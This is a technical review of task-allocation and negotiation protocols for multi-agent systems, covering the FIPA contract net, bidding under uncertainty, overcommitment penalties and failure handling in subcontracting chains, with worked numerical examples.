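Both agents followed FIPA's rules. The sender of a cancel must have dropped its intention and must believe that the receiver thinks the sender still has that intention. It should also believe that the action is planned or under way. Shop met these conditions at 13:59. C2 believed that it had delivered the crate and had no reason to think that Shop knew this. Yet from 14:00 to 14:01 each agent had a false belief about the other, and Shop's lasted a minute longer.

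Shop could also misread the replies, because inform-done can report either that the task is done or that a cancellation succeeded. Shop receives inform-done at 14:02, three minutes after sending its cancel message. If C2 then answers the cancel message with failure because it was too late to stop, Shop has an inform-done followed by a failure, both with the same conversation-id. A program that looks only at the message types could conclude that the cancellation worked and the delivery failed, when in fact the delivery was completed and the cancellation failed. Shop can avoid this by checking which action each message refers to, or by putting a reply-with label on the cancel message and looking for the reply that quotes it.

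If Shop reads them correctly, the two agents end up agreeing about the crate, but they may still disagree about the £58. In FIPA's formula, C2's intention depended on Shop's, which ended at 13:59, a minute before the delivery. In the corrected version by Paurobally and colleagues, it depended on what C2 believed about Shop, which changed at 14:01, a minute after the delivery. Neither formula is about payment, but each owner could base an argument on a different one.

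Under Flores and Kremer's rules, Shop could not cancel on its own. It would have to propose closing the commitment, and C2's report would also be a proposal to close it, because the work is done. Each agent would then owe the other a reply, and the commitment would stay on the record until one of them accepted. The rules give them a procedure for settling the matter but don't determine who should pay. Slow messages cause trouble here too, because both agents are supposed to update their records at the moment one of them issues an acceptance.

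### What current protocols settle

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols, most of them designed for agents built on large language models. It scores each on nine features, from transport and security to the handling of meaning. Thirteen explicitly support transporting messages, but far fewer explicitly support asking what a request means, keeping a shared context or verifying results.

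The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, has little or no support for clarification, context or verification. An agent using MCP can check that its call to a flight-booking tool has the right fields, but the protocol has no way to establish that both sides mean the same thing by a booking. Google's Agent2Agent protocol explicitly supports clarification and context, and partially supports verification. Two less familiar protocols, Agora and PXP, explicitly support all three.

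Yuan and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking that a step is permitted and that its result meets stated conditions or has evidence behind it. This is closer to checking whether the crate is in Bristol than whether C2 was sincere when it made its offer. They describe FIPA's language as rich in meaning but often too rigid for open-ended settings, partly because it relied on handcrafted vocabularies. None of their nine features covers what an agent owes once another agent accepts its offer.

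The scores are also judgements about written specifications, so full marks for verification mean that the specification describes a mechanism. According to Yuan and colleagues, when a protocol has no such mechanism, developers put the missing meaning into prompts, wrappers and application code. If Shop and C2 used such a protocol, whether C2's £58 was a binding offer could depend on code that their owners had written separately.

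## Choosing a service in chemical emergencies: three protocols compared

Agents that all want the same outcome are less likely to dispute what an award commits a provider to. DIADEM, a European research project on chemical accidents, built a system of such agents. The system used the contract net to choose who should supply each piece of information in an emergency, and two of the project's researchers used simulations to test whether choosing this way was worth the messages it required.

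The project ran from September 2008 to November 2011, according to up2europe's *Distributed Information Acquisition and Decision-Making for Environmental Management (DIADEM)*. It aimed to build a computer system to help emergency professionals from different organisations assess a chemical hazard together and decide how to protect the public. Örebro University's *DIADEM* lists the Danish National Crisis Management Centre and DCMR, an environmental agency in the Netherlands, among the partners.

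### Which team should measure the gas

*Dynamic Process Integration Framework* (Pavlin, Kamermans and Scafeş, 2010) described the software that connected the agents. In its example, a leaking chemical catches fire and gives off toxic fumes. Factory staff estimate how much has escaped, and a chemical expert at the site uses their figure to estimate the fumes. A second chemical expert combines that estimate with the weather to map the danger zone. A health expert then works out the likely effect on residents, and officials decide whether to evacuate them, shelter them or do nothing.

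Each expert has a software agent, which receives requests and sends the expert's answers to whoever needs them. Automatic services, such as one that detects gas from sensor data, have agents too. The agents connect during the incident because nobody can know beforehand which experts it will require. For example, officials need someone who knows how to evacuate a hospital only if the wind blows the gas towards one.

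An agent that needs a service first searches for the agents that offer it, then runs a contract net to choose among them. Suppose the second chemical expert wants a gas reading at location X, preferably with a particular device. The expert's agent sends a call for proposals to the measurement teams, and each team replies with its current location and the device it has. The expert's agent then compares the proposals using a weighted sum. It scores each term of a proposal, multiplies each score by a weight for that term's importance, and adds the results.

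Pavlin and colleagues gave no figures for this case, so the ones below are invented. Location has a weight of 0.6 and device 0.4. The location score is 1 at X and drops by 0.1 for each kilometre from X. The device score reflects precision.

| Team | Distance from X | Location score | Device score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 km | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 |
| B | 4 km | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76 |
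| C | 2 km | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 |

Team B wins narrowly because it has the preferred device. If the weight on location rises to 0.7 and the weight on the device falls to 0.3, team A wins 0.78 to 0.72. In DIADEM, a designer set default weights for each type of negotiation, and a human expert could adjust them for each incident.

*Complex negotiations in multi-agent systems* (Scafeş and Bădică) points out that a weighted sum suits only terms that the agent values independently. Here they are not really independent. A team already at X with a device that can't detect this gas would score 0.60 and beat team C, which could at least take a rough reading. The designer would have to rule out such a team by making a suitable device a condition of the call.

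In *Framework for Performance Evaluation of Service Negotiations in Agent Systems*, Scafeş and Bădică had each team estimate the extra effort the job would take before bidding. A team doesn't know which of its other outstanding bids will succeed, so it calculates a lower and an upper bound. For travel, the lower bound is the distance to X from the nearest of its current jobs, plus the distance from X to the nearest job it has bid for. The upper bound uses the farthest of each. For example, a team with current jobs 3 and 7 km from X, and outstanding bids for jobs 2 and 6 km from X, gets bounds of 5 and 13 km.

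These distances can overstate the extra effort. If X lies on the road between the job 3 km away and the one 2 km away, a team that had to visit both would drive those 5 km anyway.

### Up to 36,000 messages per agent

DIADEM's agents did not pay each other, and a provider would usually agree to help if it could. Their contract net followed FIPA's up to the award, which opened a direct channel between the requesting agent and the chosen provider. The work and any report on it took place outside the negotiation.

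Scafeş and Bădică estimated how much traffic this would create. The project required a system that could support 100 participants and at least three incidents at once. They assumed that each agent offers five services, that an agent supplies each service at most twice per incident, and that each service needs up to three others. An agent is then a provider in 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 negotiations and the initiator in 90, for a total of 120. Each negotiation takes at most three messages per provider (a call, an answer and a decision), or 297 messages with 99 providers. The 120 negotiations therefore take at most 35,640 messages, which they rounded up to 36,000.

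This is a loose upper limit. It assumes that every negotiation involves all 100 agents, and it counts all 297 messages towards an agent's load even when that agent is only a bidder and handles three. Still, Scafeş and Bădică concluded that the agents could easily manage the computation, but that the number of messages was large and only experiments could determine the actual performance.

### One initiator and 100 providers

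*Experiments with Protocols for Service Negotiation* (Bădică and Scafeş, 2011) compares the contract net with a simpler protocol and a more elaborate one. The simulation has one initiator and 100 providers. Each provider has a 0.5 chance of being able to do the job. Its utility, meaning how good its service would be for the initiator, is a random number between 0 and 1. The study used no data from real emergencies.

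The three protocols work as follows:

- In **direct task assignment**, the initiator gives the job to a provider picked at random. If that provider can't do it, it reports failure and the initiator picks another. Each attempt takes two messages, and each failed attempt takes 1% off the utility of the eventual winner.
- In the **contract net**, the initiator calls all 100 providers once and accepts the best bid from those that are able to do the job and not busy.
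- In the **iterated contract net**, the initiator runs as many rounds as it needs to select a provider, up to three.

In both kinds of contract net, a busy provider adds two messages per round and a free one adds three. This count slightly overstates the traffic because it includes three messages for a free provider that can't do the job, even though the initiator doesn't answer a refusal under FIPA's rules.

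Each provider follows one of three patterns, which give its chance of being busy in each round. The names are added here for convenience.

| Pattern | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bădică and Scafeş varied the mix of patterns in steps of 5% and ran 2,000 negotiations for each of the 231 possible mixes. Direct assignment had an average utility of around 0.5 whatever the mix and used by far the fewest messages. The contract net did much better when many providers could answer the first call, but its utility fell steeply as their number shrank. The iterated version gave nearly the same results as the contract net until almost all the providers were unavailable in the first round. Its utility then quickly returned to its maximum, but the number of messages rose to over 400.

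Bădică and Scafeş presented these results as graphs and did not derive them. The averages below come from a separate calculation based on their rules, for the three settings in which all 100 providers follow the same pattern. Each cell gives the utility, then the number of messages.

| All providers | Direct assignment | Contract net | Iterated contract net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50; 4 | 0.96; 250 | 0.96; 250 |
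| Middle | 0.50; 4 | 0.80; 210 | 0.81; 212 |
| Late | 0.50; 4 | 0; 200 | 0.96; 450 |

In direct assignment, the initiator picks a provider without comparing them, so it gets an average one, with a utility of 0.5. Half the providers can't do the job, so it needs two attempts on average. That means four messages and one failure, which reduces the utility to 0.495.

The comparison is biased toward direct assignment in one respect. In the simulation, a busy provider can't bid in a contract net but can still be assigned a task directly. A real measurement team would have to drop or delay other work to take the task, and the simulation doesn't account for that.

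### How the number of bidders affects the best offer

The contract net's results depend on how many bids the initiator can compare. If k bids are spread at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into k + 1 gaps of equal average size. The best bid therefore averages k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one bid, 0.8 for four, 0.9 for nine and 0.96 for 24.

The number of bids also varies from one negotiation to the next. If each of n providers bids with probability p, and having no bids counts as 0, the expected best offer is

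```
1 − (1 − (1 − p)^(n+1)) / ((n + 1)p)
```

A provider bids only if it is free and able. When all 100 follow the early pattern, p is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the formula gives a utility of 0.96. In the middle pattern, only a tenth are free at the first call, so p is 0.05 and the utility is 0.80. In the late pattern, no providers are free, so the initiator gets no bids and the utility is 0.

The formula also shows how little the last bidders add. Suppose that half the providers are free, as in the early pattern, but the initiator calls only some of them:

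| Providers called | Expected best offer | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 50 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 250 |

Calling the first 40 providers brings the initiator to 0.90 and takes 100 messages. Calling the other 60 adds 0.06 and takes another 150 messages. An initiator with limited bandwidth would do better to call only 40, unless it has reason to think the best providers are among those it leaves out.

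These figures depend heavily on the assumption that utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with some providers nearly worthless and others nearly perfect. If every able provider had a utility between 0.8 and 1, direct assignment would get about 0.89 and the contract net about 0.99. The contract net would still need 250 messages instead of four, for a gain of only 0.10. The utilities of trained teams with similar equipment may well be closer to this narrower range.

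The simulation also assumes every bid is accurate, so the initiator always gets the utility it was promised. The formula would not hold if providers exaggerated, because the highest bid might then come from the provider that exaggerated most.

### When it pays to ask again

In the iterated version, providers never change their bids between rounds. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether an initiator can bargain for better terms. Further rounds help only because providers that were busy earlier may be free to bid later.

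In the late setting, an initiator following FIPA's iterated protocol would have to start a new negotiation once every provider had refused the first call. It could also do this with the ordinary contract net, so the rise from 0 to 0.96 is an argument for calling again later rather than for the iterated protocol.

The initiator in the simulation stops as soon as it can select a provider, even if the bid is poor, so the iterated version does worst when a few providers are available early. The next table, calculated the same way as the earlier ones, shows mixes of the early and late patterns.

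| Early providers | Late providers | Contract net | Iterated contract net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.96; 250 | 0.96; 250 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.81; 210 | 0.81; 211 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.65; 205 | 0.71; 219 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.45; 203 | 0.68; 262 |
| 0 | 100 | 0; 200 | 0.96; 450 |

With five early providers, the initiator gets no bids in 24% of negotiations and only one or two in another 66%. The ordinary contract net then does slightly worse than direct assignment. The iterated version fixes the negotiations that get no bids, but an initiator with a single bid of 0.2 accepts it before the other 95 providers become available, so it would do better with no early providers.

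A better rule would compare the best bid so far with what another round is likely to bring. If the initiator holds a bid worth u and expects k new ones, the average gain from another round is

```
(1 − u) − (1 − u^(k+1)) / (k + 1)
```

Suppose another round would bring 25 new bids and require about 250 messages, roughly as the second round does when nearly all the providers follow the late pattern. An initiator would gain 0.46 on average if its best bid so far were 0.5, 0.16 if it were 0.8, and only 0.015 if it were 0.96. These gains assume the earlier bid remains open while the initiator waits, which a real team might not agree to.

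Waiting also takes time, and the simulation applies no penalty for it. In a chemical fire, the delay may matter more than the messages, since a gas reading loses value as the cloud moves. With 25 new bids to come, an initiator holding a bid of 0.8 should wait only if the delay would reduce the value of the service by less than about 17%. If it holds a bid of 0.96, the limit is about 1.5%.

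## Providers that bid for several jobs at once

Bădică and Scafeş simulated a single initiator, so their providers never had to choose between customers. In a busier market, a provider often receives a new call while it is still waiting for answers to earlier bids. It has to name a price for a job whose cost may depend on which of those bids win, and decide whether to offer capacity it may already have promised to someone else. Smith let only idle nodes bid, and a node that won several tasks queued them. A courier that has promised delivery within 8 hours can't just queue its jobs, because it might miss the deadline.

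### Freight centres that bid their marginal cost

Sandholm (1993) supplied the bidding rule that Smith had not specified and tested it in TRACONET, a system in which freight dispatch centres passed deliveries to one another. Each centre planned the cheapest routes it could find for its own trucks and deliveries, then looked for deliveries that another centre could make for less.

Both the announcing centre and the bidding centre base their prices on marginal cost. Let f(T) be the cost of the cheapest routes that cover a set of deliveries T. A centre that holds T would save f(T) − f(T − x) by handing over delivery x, so it announces x with that amount as its maximum price. A second centre calculates its marginal cost of adding x and bids that amount if it is below the maximum price.

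Suppose the first centre would save £180 and the second would spend £140. The trade leaves them £40 better off in total, whatever price they agree on. In Sandholm's experiment the price was halfway between the maximum and the bid, which here is £160, so each centre gains £20. The centres used quick estimates of f because the time needed to find the best routes grows exponentially.

Agents that trade one delivery at a time can miss good deals. If a truck has two deliveries on the same street, giving up one saves almost nothing because the truck still has to go there, while giving up both saves the whole trip. Sandholm therefore had some versions of TRACONET announce such deliveries as a bundle.

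Sandholm meant the system for companies that compete as well as cooperate. Its centres make only trades they expect to profit from, but they bid what they believe the job will cost them. A selfish centre would bid more. The announcement shows the £180 maximum, so the second centre could bid £170 instead of £140, which would raise the price to £175 and its profit from £20 to £35. Sandholm thought making the price equal to the bid would be more realistic among competitors, but then a centre that bid its true cost would earn nothing. Under either rule, a centre can earn more by bidding above cost, and only the risk of losing to a cheaper rival limits how far above.

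### When the cost depends on another bid

Even an honest provider may not know its marginal cost. Suppose that on another day C2 has one van and no work. It has bid to take one crate to Bristol and another to Newcastle, and has not heard back about either. A third customer now calls for proposals to take a crate to Bath, which is close to Bristol.

The Bristol trip costs £150, the Bath trip £140, and one trip to both £175. Newcastle costs £90 but lies in the opposite direction, so if C2 has to go both north and south it must hire a second van for £60. The cost of adding Bath then depends on which of the two pending bids win:

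| Pending bids that win | Cost without Bath | Cost with Bath | Marginal cost of Bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £140 | £140 |
| Bristol only | £150 | £175 | £25 |
| Newcastle only | £90 | £290 | £200 |
| Both | £300 | £325 | £25 |

Sandholm described four ways to set the bid in this position. The safe price is the highest marginal cost in the table, £200. C2 can't lose money at that price, but it probably won't win. The opportunistic price is the lowest, £25, and C2 loses £115 if it wins Bath and nothing else. C2 can also assume that all its pending bids will win, which gives £25 again, or that none will, which gives £140.

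TRACONET's centres assumed that none of their pending bids would succeed. This makes the marginal cost quick to calculate, and Sandholm considered it the better approximation when bids seldom succeed, as in a network with many agents. If each of C2's pending bids has a one in ten chance of success, the expected marginal cost of Bath is about £134, close to £140. If each has an even chance, it falls to about £98, and a bid of £140 would be well above C2's expected cost.

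A TRACONET centre was bound by its bid, so before bidding it had to check that its trucks could manage every delivery it had bid for, in case it won them all. The check took longer with each pending bid, and more announcements arrived while a centre was working through it. Some centres fell so far behind that Sandholm had them ignore announcements older than a set limit. Smith had left out messages to losing bidders to reduce traffic, but Sandholm added them because a centre can price its next bid more accurately once it knows which earlier bids have failed.

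### A week of deliveries in Finland

The main experiment used a week of real data on vehicles and 771 deliveries from five dispatch centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. Sandholm reported that about half an hour of negotiation reduced transport costs considerably.

A second comparison tested pending bids more directly, by letting centres have several announcements and bids open at once in one run and only one of each in the other. With several open, costs fell faster per round of negotiation, but not steadily. Occasionally a centre won a delivery that was no longer profitable because its routes had changed since it bid, and it had to take the delivery anyway. Other trades partly made up for these losses. With one bid at a time, every centre's costs fell steadily but over more rounds. Those rounds were shorter because each centre had fewer messages to handle,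 so the comparison doesn't show which method took less time overall.

A centre in this experiment might have to make a delivery at a loss, but the check it made before bidding ensured that it had a truck for every delivery it took on.

### The eager bidder problem

That check has a drawback, since a provider earns nothing from capacity it holds for a losing bid. A provider that reserves capacity as soon as it bids may turn away work and then lose the bid, but one that waits until it wins may end up with more jobs than it can do. Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001) named this dilemma in *The eager bidder problem*. They compared several strategies, including a statistical one, and concluded that none was best in every setting.

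*The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol* (Schillo, Fischer and Knabe, 2001), a companion DFKI paper, quantifies how much is lost when providers cautiously bid for one job at a time. In its example, 100 initiators have one task each, and 100 providers can each do one task. The deadlines are too close together for a provider to wait for one answer before bidding again, so each cautious provider bids only once, to an initiator picked at random.

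The probability that a given provider does not bid for a given task is 0.99, so the probability that none of the 100 providers bids for it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. On average, 63 tasks therefore receive at least one bid and 37 receive none. Each of the 63 goes to one provider, so 37 providers are idle while 37 initiators still need help. Schillo and colleagues gave a provider's chance of success as about 0.64 and described the idle share as almost a third, but the exact figures are 0.634 and a little over a third.

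Suppose instead that all the providers are eager, so each bids for all 100 tasks and reserves nothing. Each initiator again picks a winner at random. On average, 37 providers win nothing, 37 win one task, and 26 win two or more. Those 26 win 63 tasks between them but can carry out only one each, so 37 tasks go undone, the same number as before.

The two failures are equally common, but the second is worse for customers because a customer whose courier has promised the same van to someone else believes the crate is on its way, whereas one who receives no bids knows this at the deadline and can call for bids again.

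### Asking the best bidder to confirm

Schillo and colleagues proposed to delay the commitment until a provider knows that a particular job is its own if it wants it. In their contract net with confirmation, Shop's negotiation would go as follows:

1. Shop sends its call for proposals, and the couriers propose or refuse as usual. The proposals are not binding, so no courier has to reserve a van.
2. Shop sorts the proposals from best to worst and sends a request to the best bidder, C2, asking whether it can actually do the job.
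3. C2 checks whether it still has a van free. If it does, it replies with an agree message and is now committed. Otherwise, it refuses.
4. If C2 refuses, or doesn't answer by a second deadline, Shop sends the same request to the next courier on its list, C4, and so on.
5. Once a courier agrees, Shop sends it the usual acceptance and rejects the couriers it hasn't asked. The winner does the job and reports back.

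Schillo and colleagues count two extra messages if the first bidder agrees, and 2n if all n providers refuse. The second figure overstates the increase, because a courier that has just refused doesn't need a rejection as well. If the r-th courier that Shop asks is the first to agree, the negotiation takes r + 1 more messages than the standard version. Shop's earlier negotiation, which took 28 messages, would now take 30 if C2 agreed, 31 if C2 refused and C4 agreed, and 34 if all seven bidders refused.

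In the market with 100 tasks, every provider can bid for every task. An initiator that is still searching always has a free provider left on its list, so every task eventually gets one. If the initiators take turns and each goes through its bidders in random order, they need about 424 requests in total. This adds 524 messages to the standard protocol's 30,100, an increase of less than 2%, and raises the number of completed tasks from 63 to 100.

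Waiting time is the larger drawback. By the last turn only one provider is free, and the initiator has to ask about 50 on average, one after another, before finding it. The wait is longer if all the initiators rank the providers in the same order, as they might if they all want the cheapest. The second initiator then has to ask two providers, the third three, and the last all 100, for a total of 5,050 requests.

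These figures come from arithmetic. Schillo and colleagues likewise supported the protocol by analysing it, without experiments.

Sandholm had already considered and rejected non-binding bids in 1993. A centre would have to keep a delivery in its own plans until the winner confirmed, and those plans might change in the meantime, so the initiator would face the same problem. With confirmation, this gap remains but is short, lasting only from the request to the reply.

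Chains of subcontracting need a further step. Suppose C2 again plans to send the crate by rail and has based its £58 offer on a carrier's price. With confirmation at both levels, no carrier has to hold space while C2 waits for Shop's decision, but the cheapest carrier may then refuse when C2 asks it to confirm. C2 would then have to refuse Shop, even if the next-cheapest carrier would let it deliver for £63. At £3 per hour of waiting, an offer of £63 would score £87, which still beats C4's £90.

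Schillo and colleagues therefore let a provider in C2's position answer the request with a second proposal, which is binding. C2 first gets the next carrier to commit, then offers to do the job for Shop for £63, and Shop compares this with the other bids. If Shop rejects the offer, C2 has to release the carrier, which has held space for nothing, so a little of the original waste returns.

The protocol works well for honest couriers that are unsure of their capacity, but a selfish one can exploit it. Since there is no penalty for refusing, C2 can offer to take the Bath crate for £60, agree if it has meanwhile won the Bristol job, and refuse if it hasn't. This is a sensible way to use a half-empty van, but the Bath customer has to wait longer and can no longer tell whether a low price is firm. A hostile courier could do more damage by having five agents under its control each bid £1 and then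 stay silent. If the second deadline is ten minutes, the customer loses 50 minutes before it reaches a genuine bidder. The second proposal also lets C2 offer £58 to reach the top of the list, then blame its carrier and raise the price.

### Provisional bids and final bids

Aknine, Pinson and Shakun's extended protocol of 2004 goes through bidding and allocation twice. Providers first make temporary bids, which they can update if their situation changes, and the initiator assigns the task only in the second phase. A provider can therefore take part in several negotiations at once and adjust its offers in each as the others progress. If the second phase doesn't produce a suitable provider, the initiator can repeat an earlier stage.

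Noack, Marsh and Shekh (2015), in *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, compared it with the ordinary contract net. They simulated a team of agents that had to destroy stationary targets, each of which was a task for one agent, and ran every setting 1,000 times. When no agents were lost and there were as many agents as targets, the results were:

| | Contract net | Extended protocol |
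|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99.97% | 99.98% |
| Average time to assign a task | 2.00 steps | 3.24 steps |
| Messages with 20 agents and 20 tasks | 833 | 1,636 |
| Messages with 100 agents and 100 tasks | 19,592 | 40,158 |

The second phase doubled the traffic but did not improve the completion rate, which was already close to its maximum. Most assignments still took only a few steps, though the longest took 188.

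The simulation is a rather unfair test of the extended protocol on the eager bidder problem, because its agents did not schedule their work. The extended protocol expects a provider to calculate its bid from its schedule, and Noack and colleagues warned that the lack of scheduling may have affected the result. The experiment gives a fair idea of the second phase's overhead but little evidence of its benefit to providers that would otherwise promise too much.

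Noack and colleagues also assumed that all the agents were cooperative and honest. A selfish provider could bait the initiator with a low temporary bid, then bid higher in the second phase, once the initiator has shown interest. The initiator can't tell whether the provider's situation has really changed. It can start again with the other bidders, but that takes time, and a provider that knows the initiator is in a hurry can exploit this.

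### Paying to withdraw

In both of these protocols, a provider can change its mind without penalty up to a certain point. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) instead proposes contracts that set a penalty for each side as well as a price for the job. Either side can withdraw at any time by paying its penalty to the other. The size of the penalty determines how binding the contract is, from not at all when it is zero to binding in practice when it is very high.

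Smith's initiators could cancel a partly completed task without paying anything. As Sandholm and Lesser observed, this worked because wasted effort didn't matter to the provider, but it does matter to agents with different owners. These agents could list in the contract every event that would release them, such as a breakdown or a better offer, but the list would soon become unmanageable, and one side often can't check whether the other's van has really broken down. If an agent can instead withdraw by paying a penalty, nobody has to check its reason, because each agent decides for itself whether withdrawing is worth the money.

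A provider can bid for more jobs than it can handle and pay to withdraw from the extra ones. It no longer needs the slow check that delayed TRACONET's centres, and it can base its bid on a rough estimate and do the careful calculation only if it wins.

Sandholm and Lesser also showed that the option to withdraw can make a deal possible where no binding contract would suit both sides. In their example, an initiator expects an offer from another provider at a price from 0 to 100, with every price equally likely, so on average it would pay 50. The provider expects an offer of work from another customer at a price from 0 to 110, or 55 on average. The initiator won't commit to paying more than 50 and the provider won't commit to accepting less than 55, so they can't agree on a binding price.

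Now let them agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the initiator and 20 for the provider. Once each has seen its own outside offer, the provider decides first whether to withdraw:

- The initiator withdraws if its outside offer is below 22.5, since it would then pay less than 52.5 even with the penalty. The chance of this is 22.5%.
- The provider withdraws if its outside offer is above about 87.

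On average, the initiator now pays about 45.8 instead of 50, and the provider receives about 61.7 instead of 55. Both do better because each can still take a very good outside offer, and neither has to take a very bad one.

The provider withdraws only for an outside offer above 87, although with a penalty of 20, any offer above 72.5 would leave it with more than the contract price. It waits because the initiator may withdraw first, which would free the provider and bring it a payment of 30. So a selfish provider with an offer of 80 stays in the contract. If the initiator has an outside offer of 30, it stays too, and the deal goes ahead at 52.5. Both would have been better off if the provider had withdrawn. The provider would have kept 60 after paying the penalty, and the initiator would have paid 30 and received 20, a net cost of 10.

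Sandholm and Lesser proved that these contracts can still benefit both sides when agents hold out in this way. Leveled commitment is the only method here whose designers analyzed how selfish agents would use it. The proof assumes that each agent knows the range and likelihood of the other's outside offers, and that an agent that withdraws actually pays. FIPA's contract net has no payment message, so someone outside the protocol would have to hold a deposit or collect the debt.

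Bergenti, Poggi and Somacher extended the contract net to include an option to withdraw. In their version, negotiation continues after the award until the task is done, and the value of the deal to each agent changes over time.

### How many bids to make

With a known penalty, a provider can work out how far to overcommit itself, much as an airline decides how many tickets to sell for a flight. Suppose a courier has room for one job, on which it would make a profit g. Each of its bids has a chance w of winning, independently of the others, and for each extra job that it wins and drops it pays a penalty b. It already has k bids pending. If a further bid wins, it brings in g provided that none of the others wins, and otherwise it costs b. The courier should therefore make the bid if

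```
(1 − w)^k  >  b / (g + b)
```

With a profit of £20 and a one in five chance for each bid, the penalty determines the courier's behaviour as follows:

| Penalty | Bids it should make | Chance of winning at least one | Chance of winning two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 8 | 83% | 50% |
| £20 | 4 | 59% | 18% |
| £60 | 2 | 36% | 4% |
| £100 | 1 | 20% | 0% |

A courier that faces no penalty for breaking a proposal should bid for every job it sees. FIPA's standard makes proposals binding but sets no such penalty. The confirmation protocol lets an honest courier avoid promising the same van twice, but it doesn't stop a selfish one from agreeing to two requests and serving the customer who pays more.

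A penalty of £100 makes a courier behave like the cautious one in the DFKI example, which is reliable but idle four times out of five. A sensible penalty is in between, close to what a customer loses when its courier drops out, because the courier then has to count that loss as its own.

The calculation is reliable only if the estimate of w is accurate. Schillo and colleagues pointed out that statistical methods need data gathered over a long period, and that airlines overbook even with such data. Old data can mislead when agents join and leave the market. If C2's strongest rival leaves and C2's chance of winning each bid rises from one in five to one in two, four bids, previously a prudent number, now have a 69% chance of producing two or more awards. The bids also aren't really independent. On a day when most other couriers are fully booked, C2 is likely to win nearly everything it bids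 for, and its customers will find it hardest to replace.

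## Providers that fail in the middle of a job

A courier that has promised the same van twice can still send its customer a failure message, but one whose program has crashed can't. FIPA set no rule for a result that never arrives. If C2's program crashes at noon, Shop can't tell from the lack of messages, because a courier that is driving normally doesn't send any either.

Smith made the initiator responsible for monitoring the task, allowed for interim reports, and expected the initiator to detect a provider's failure and announce the task again. He did not specify how the initiator would distinguish a failed provider from a slow one. FIPA's contract net has no interim reports, so an initiator has even less information about the provider's progress between the award and the result.

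The usual remedy is timeout and retry, in which the initiator calls for proposals again if the result has not arrived by the time the provider promised. This works acceptably for a single job but badly when providers subcontract to other providers.

### One crash in a chain of four agents

In an invented example, an agent called City needs a flood map and awards the job to Mapper. Mapper needs a rain forecast and hires Forecaster, which needs radar data and hires Radar. Each task takes an hour once its inputs are ready, so Radar should finish at 10:00, Forecaster at 11:00 and Mapper at 12:00. Each initiator waits 15 minutes past the promised time before it calls for proposals again, and bidding takes almost no time. At 9:30, while Radar is still working, Forecaster crashes.

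| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 | Forecaster crashes |
| 10:00 | Radar finishes and sends its data to an agent that is no longer running |
| 11:15 | Mapper gives up on the forecast and hires a second forecaster, which hires a second radar agent |
| 12:15 | City gives up on the map and hires a second mapper, which starts the whole chain again |
| 14:15 | The first Mapper finishes a map that City has stopped waiting for |
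| 15:15 | City gets its map from the second mapper |

The map takes six and a quarter hours instead of three, although only one agent failed and it hadn't yet begun its own hour of work. Its failure makes every customer above it time out in turn, so healthy agents such as Mapper lose their contracts too. Dellarocas and Klein (2000) called this cascade "unzippering" in *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems*.

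City could avoid the second restart by waiting two hours longer, but then it would also wait two hours longer whenever Mapper itself crashed. It would work better for Mapper to tell City at 11:15 that it was running late, but FIPA's contract net has no message for this. With such a message, City could wait for the first map and have it at 14:15.

The crash also wastes other agents' time. Radar spends half an hour working for a customer that has crashed, and Dellarocas and Klein call such work orphaned. Under FIPA's rules only the initiator can cancel a job, and Radar's has crashed. Smith's termination message also made a provider stop its subcontracts, but a crashed node in the middle of the chain can't pass the message on.

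Finally, the directory still lists Forecaster, so Mapper may include it when calling for proposals at 11:15. The wasted message matters little, but a dead agent sends neither a proposal nor a refusal, so an initiator that waits for every answer must wait until the deadline each time.

### A service that watches for crashes

Dellarocas and Klein wanted to relieve agents of this work. They distinguished "survivalist" agents, which carry their own code for handling failures, from "citizen" agents, which follow simple rules and rely on shared institutions when something goes wrong, much as people rely on the police and the courts. Agents register with one such institution, an exception-handling service, and tell it which protocol they use. The service then creates monitoring agents, called sentinels, to look for the faults typical of that protocol.

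For crashes in a contract net, the service does four things:

- It regularly asks each provider that has a job whether it is alive, until the provider returns its result or stops answering.
- It removes a dead provider from the directory.
- It tells the dead provider's customer to call for proposals again immediately. Customers further up the chain keep waiting, because their own providers are still alive.
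- If the dead provider had hired others, the service creates a proxy to find new customers for their work. The proxy registers in the directory and bids when another agent wants the same subtask.

The proxy can usually offer an early finish because part of the work is already done. In the flood example, suppose the service polls every minute and detects the crash at 9:31. Mapper hires a second forecaster, which calls for radar data. The proxy offers Radar's data in 29 minutes, while a new radar agent would need an hour. The second forecaster has the data at 10:00, and City gets its map at noon as planned.

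The proxy can recover less if Forecaster crashes at 10:30. Radar has finished by then, and its data is lost with Forecaster, so the proxy has no unfinished work to offer. The second forecaster has to start with new radar data, and the map arrives at 13:31, still well before the 15:15 arrival with timeouts alone.

A proxy is useful only if the replacement needs the same subtasks as the failed agent. Dellarocas and Klein suggested cancelling the orphaned subtasks instead when agents divide up the work differently or results go out of date quickly.

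### How much time the service saved

Dellarocas and Klein tested the service in a simulation with a reliable network. Three initiators repeatedly announced large tasks. Each provider that won a task hired two others, down to a fourth level, so a full tree had 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 agents. Any free provider could do any task. When a provider died, the simulator replaced it with one that had the same skills.

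Short tasks lasted 1,000 cycles of the simulator and long tasks 10,000. Providers lasted for about 100 short tasks or 10 long ones on average. There were either 50 providers, enough for all three trees at once, or 16, barely enough for one. Each setting was tested without failures, with timeout and retry, and with the service.

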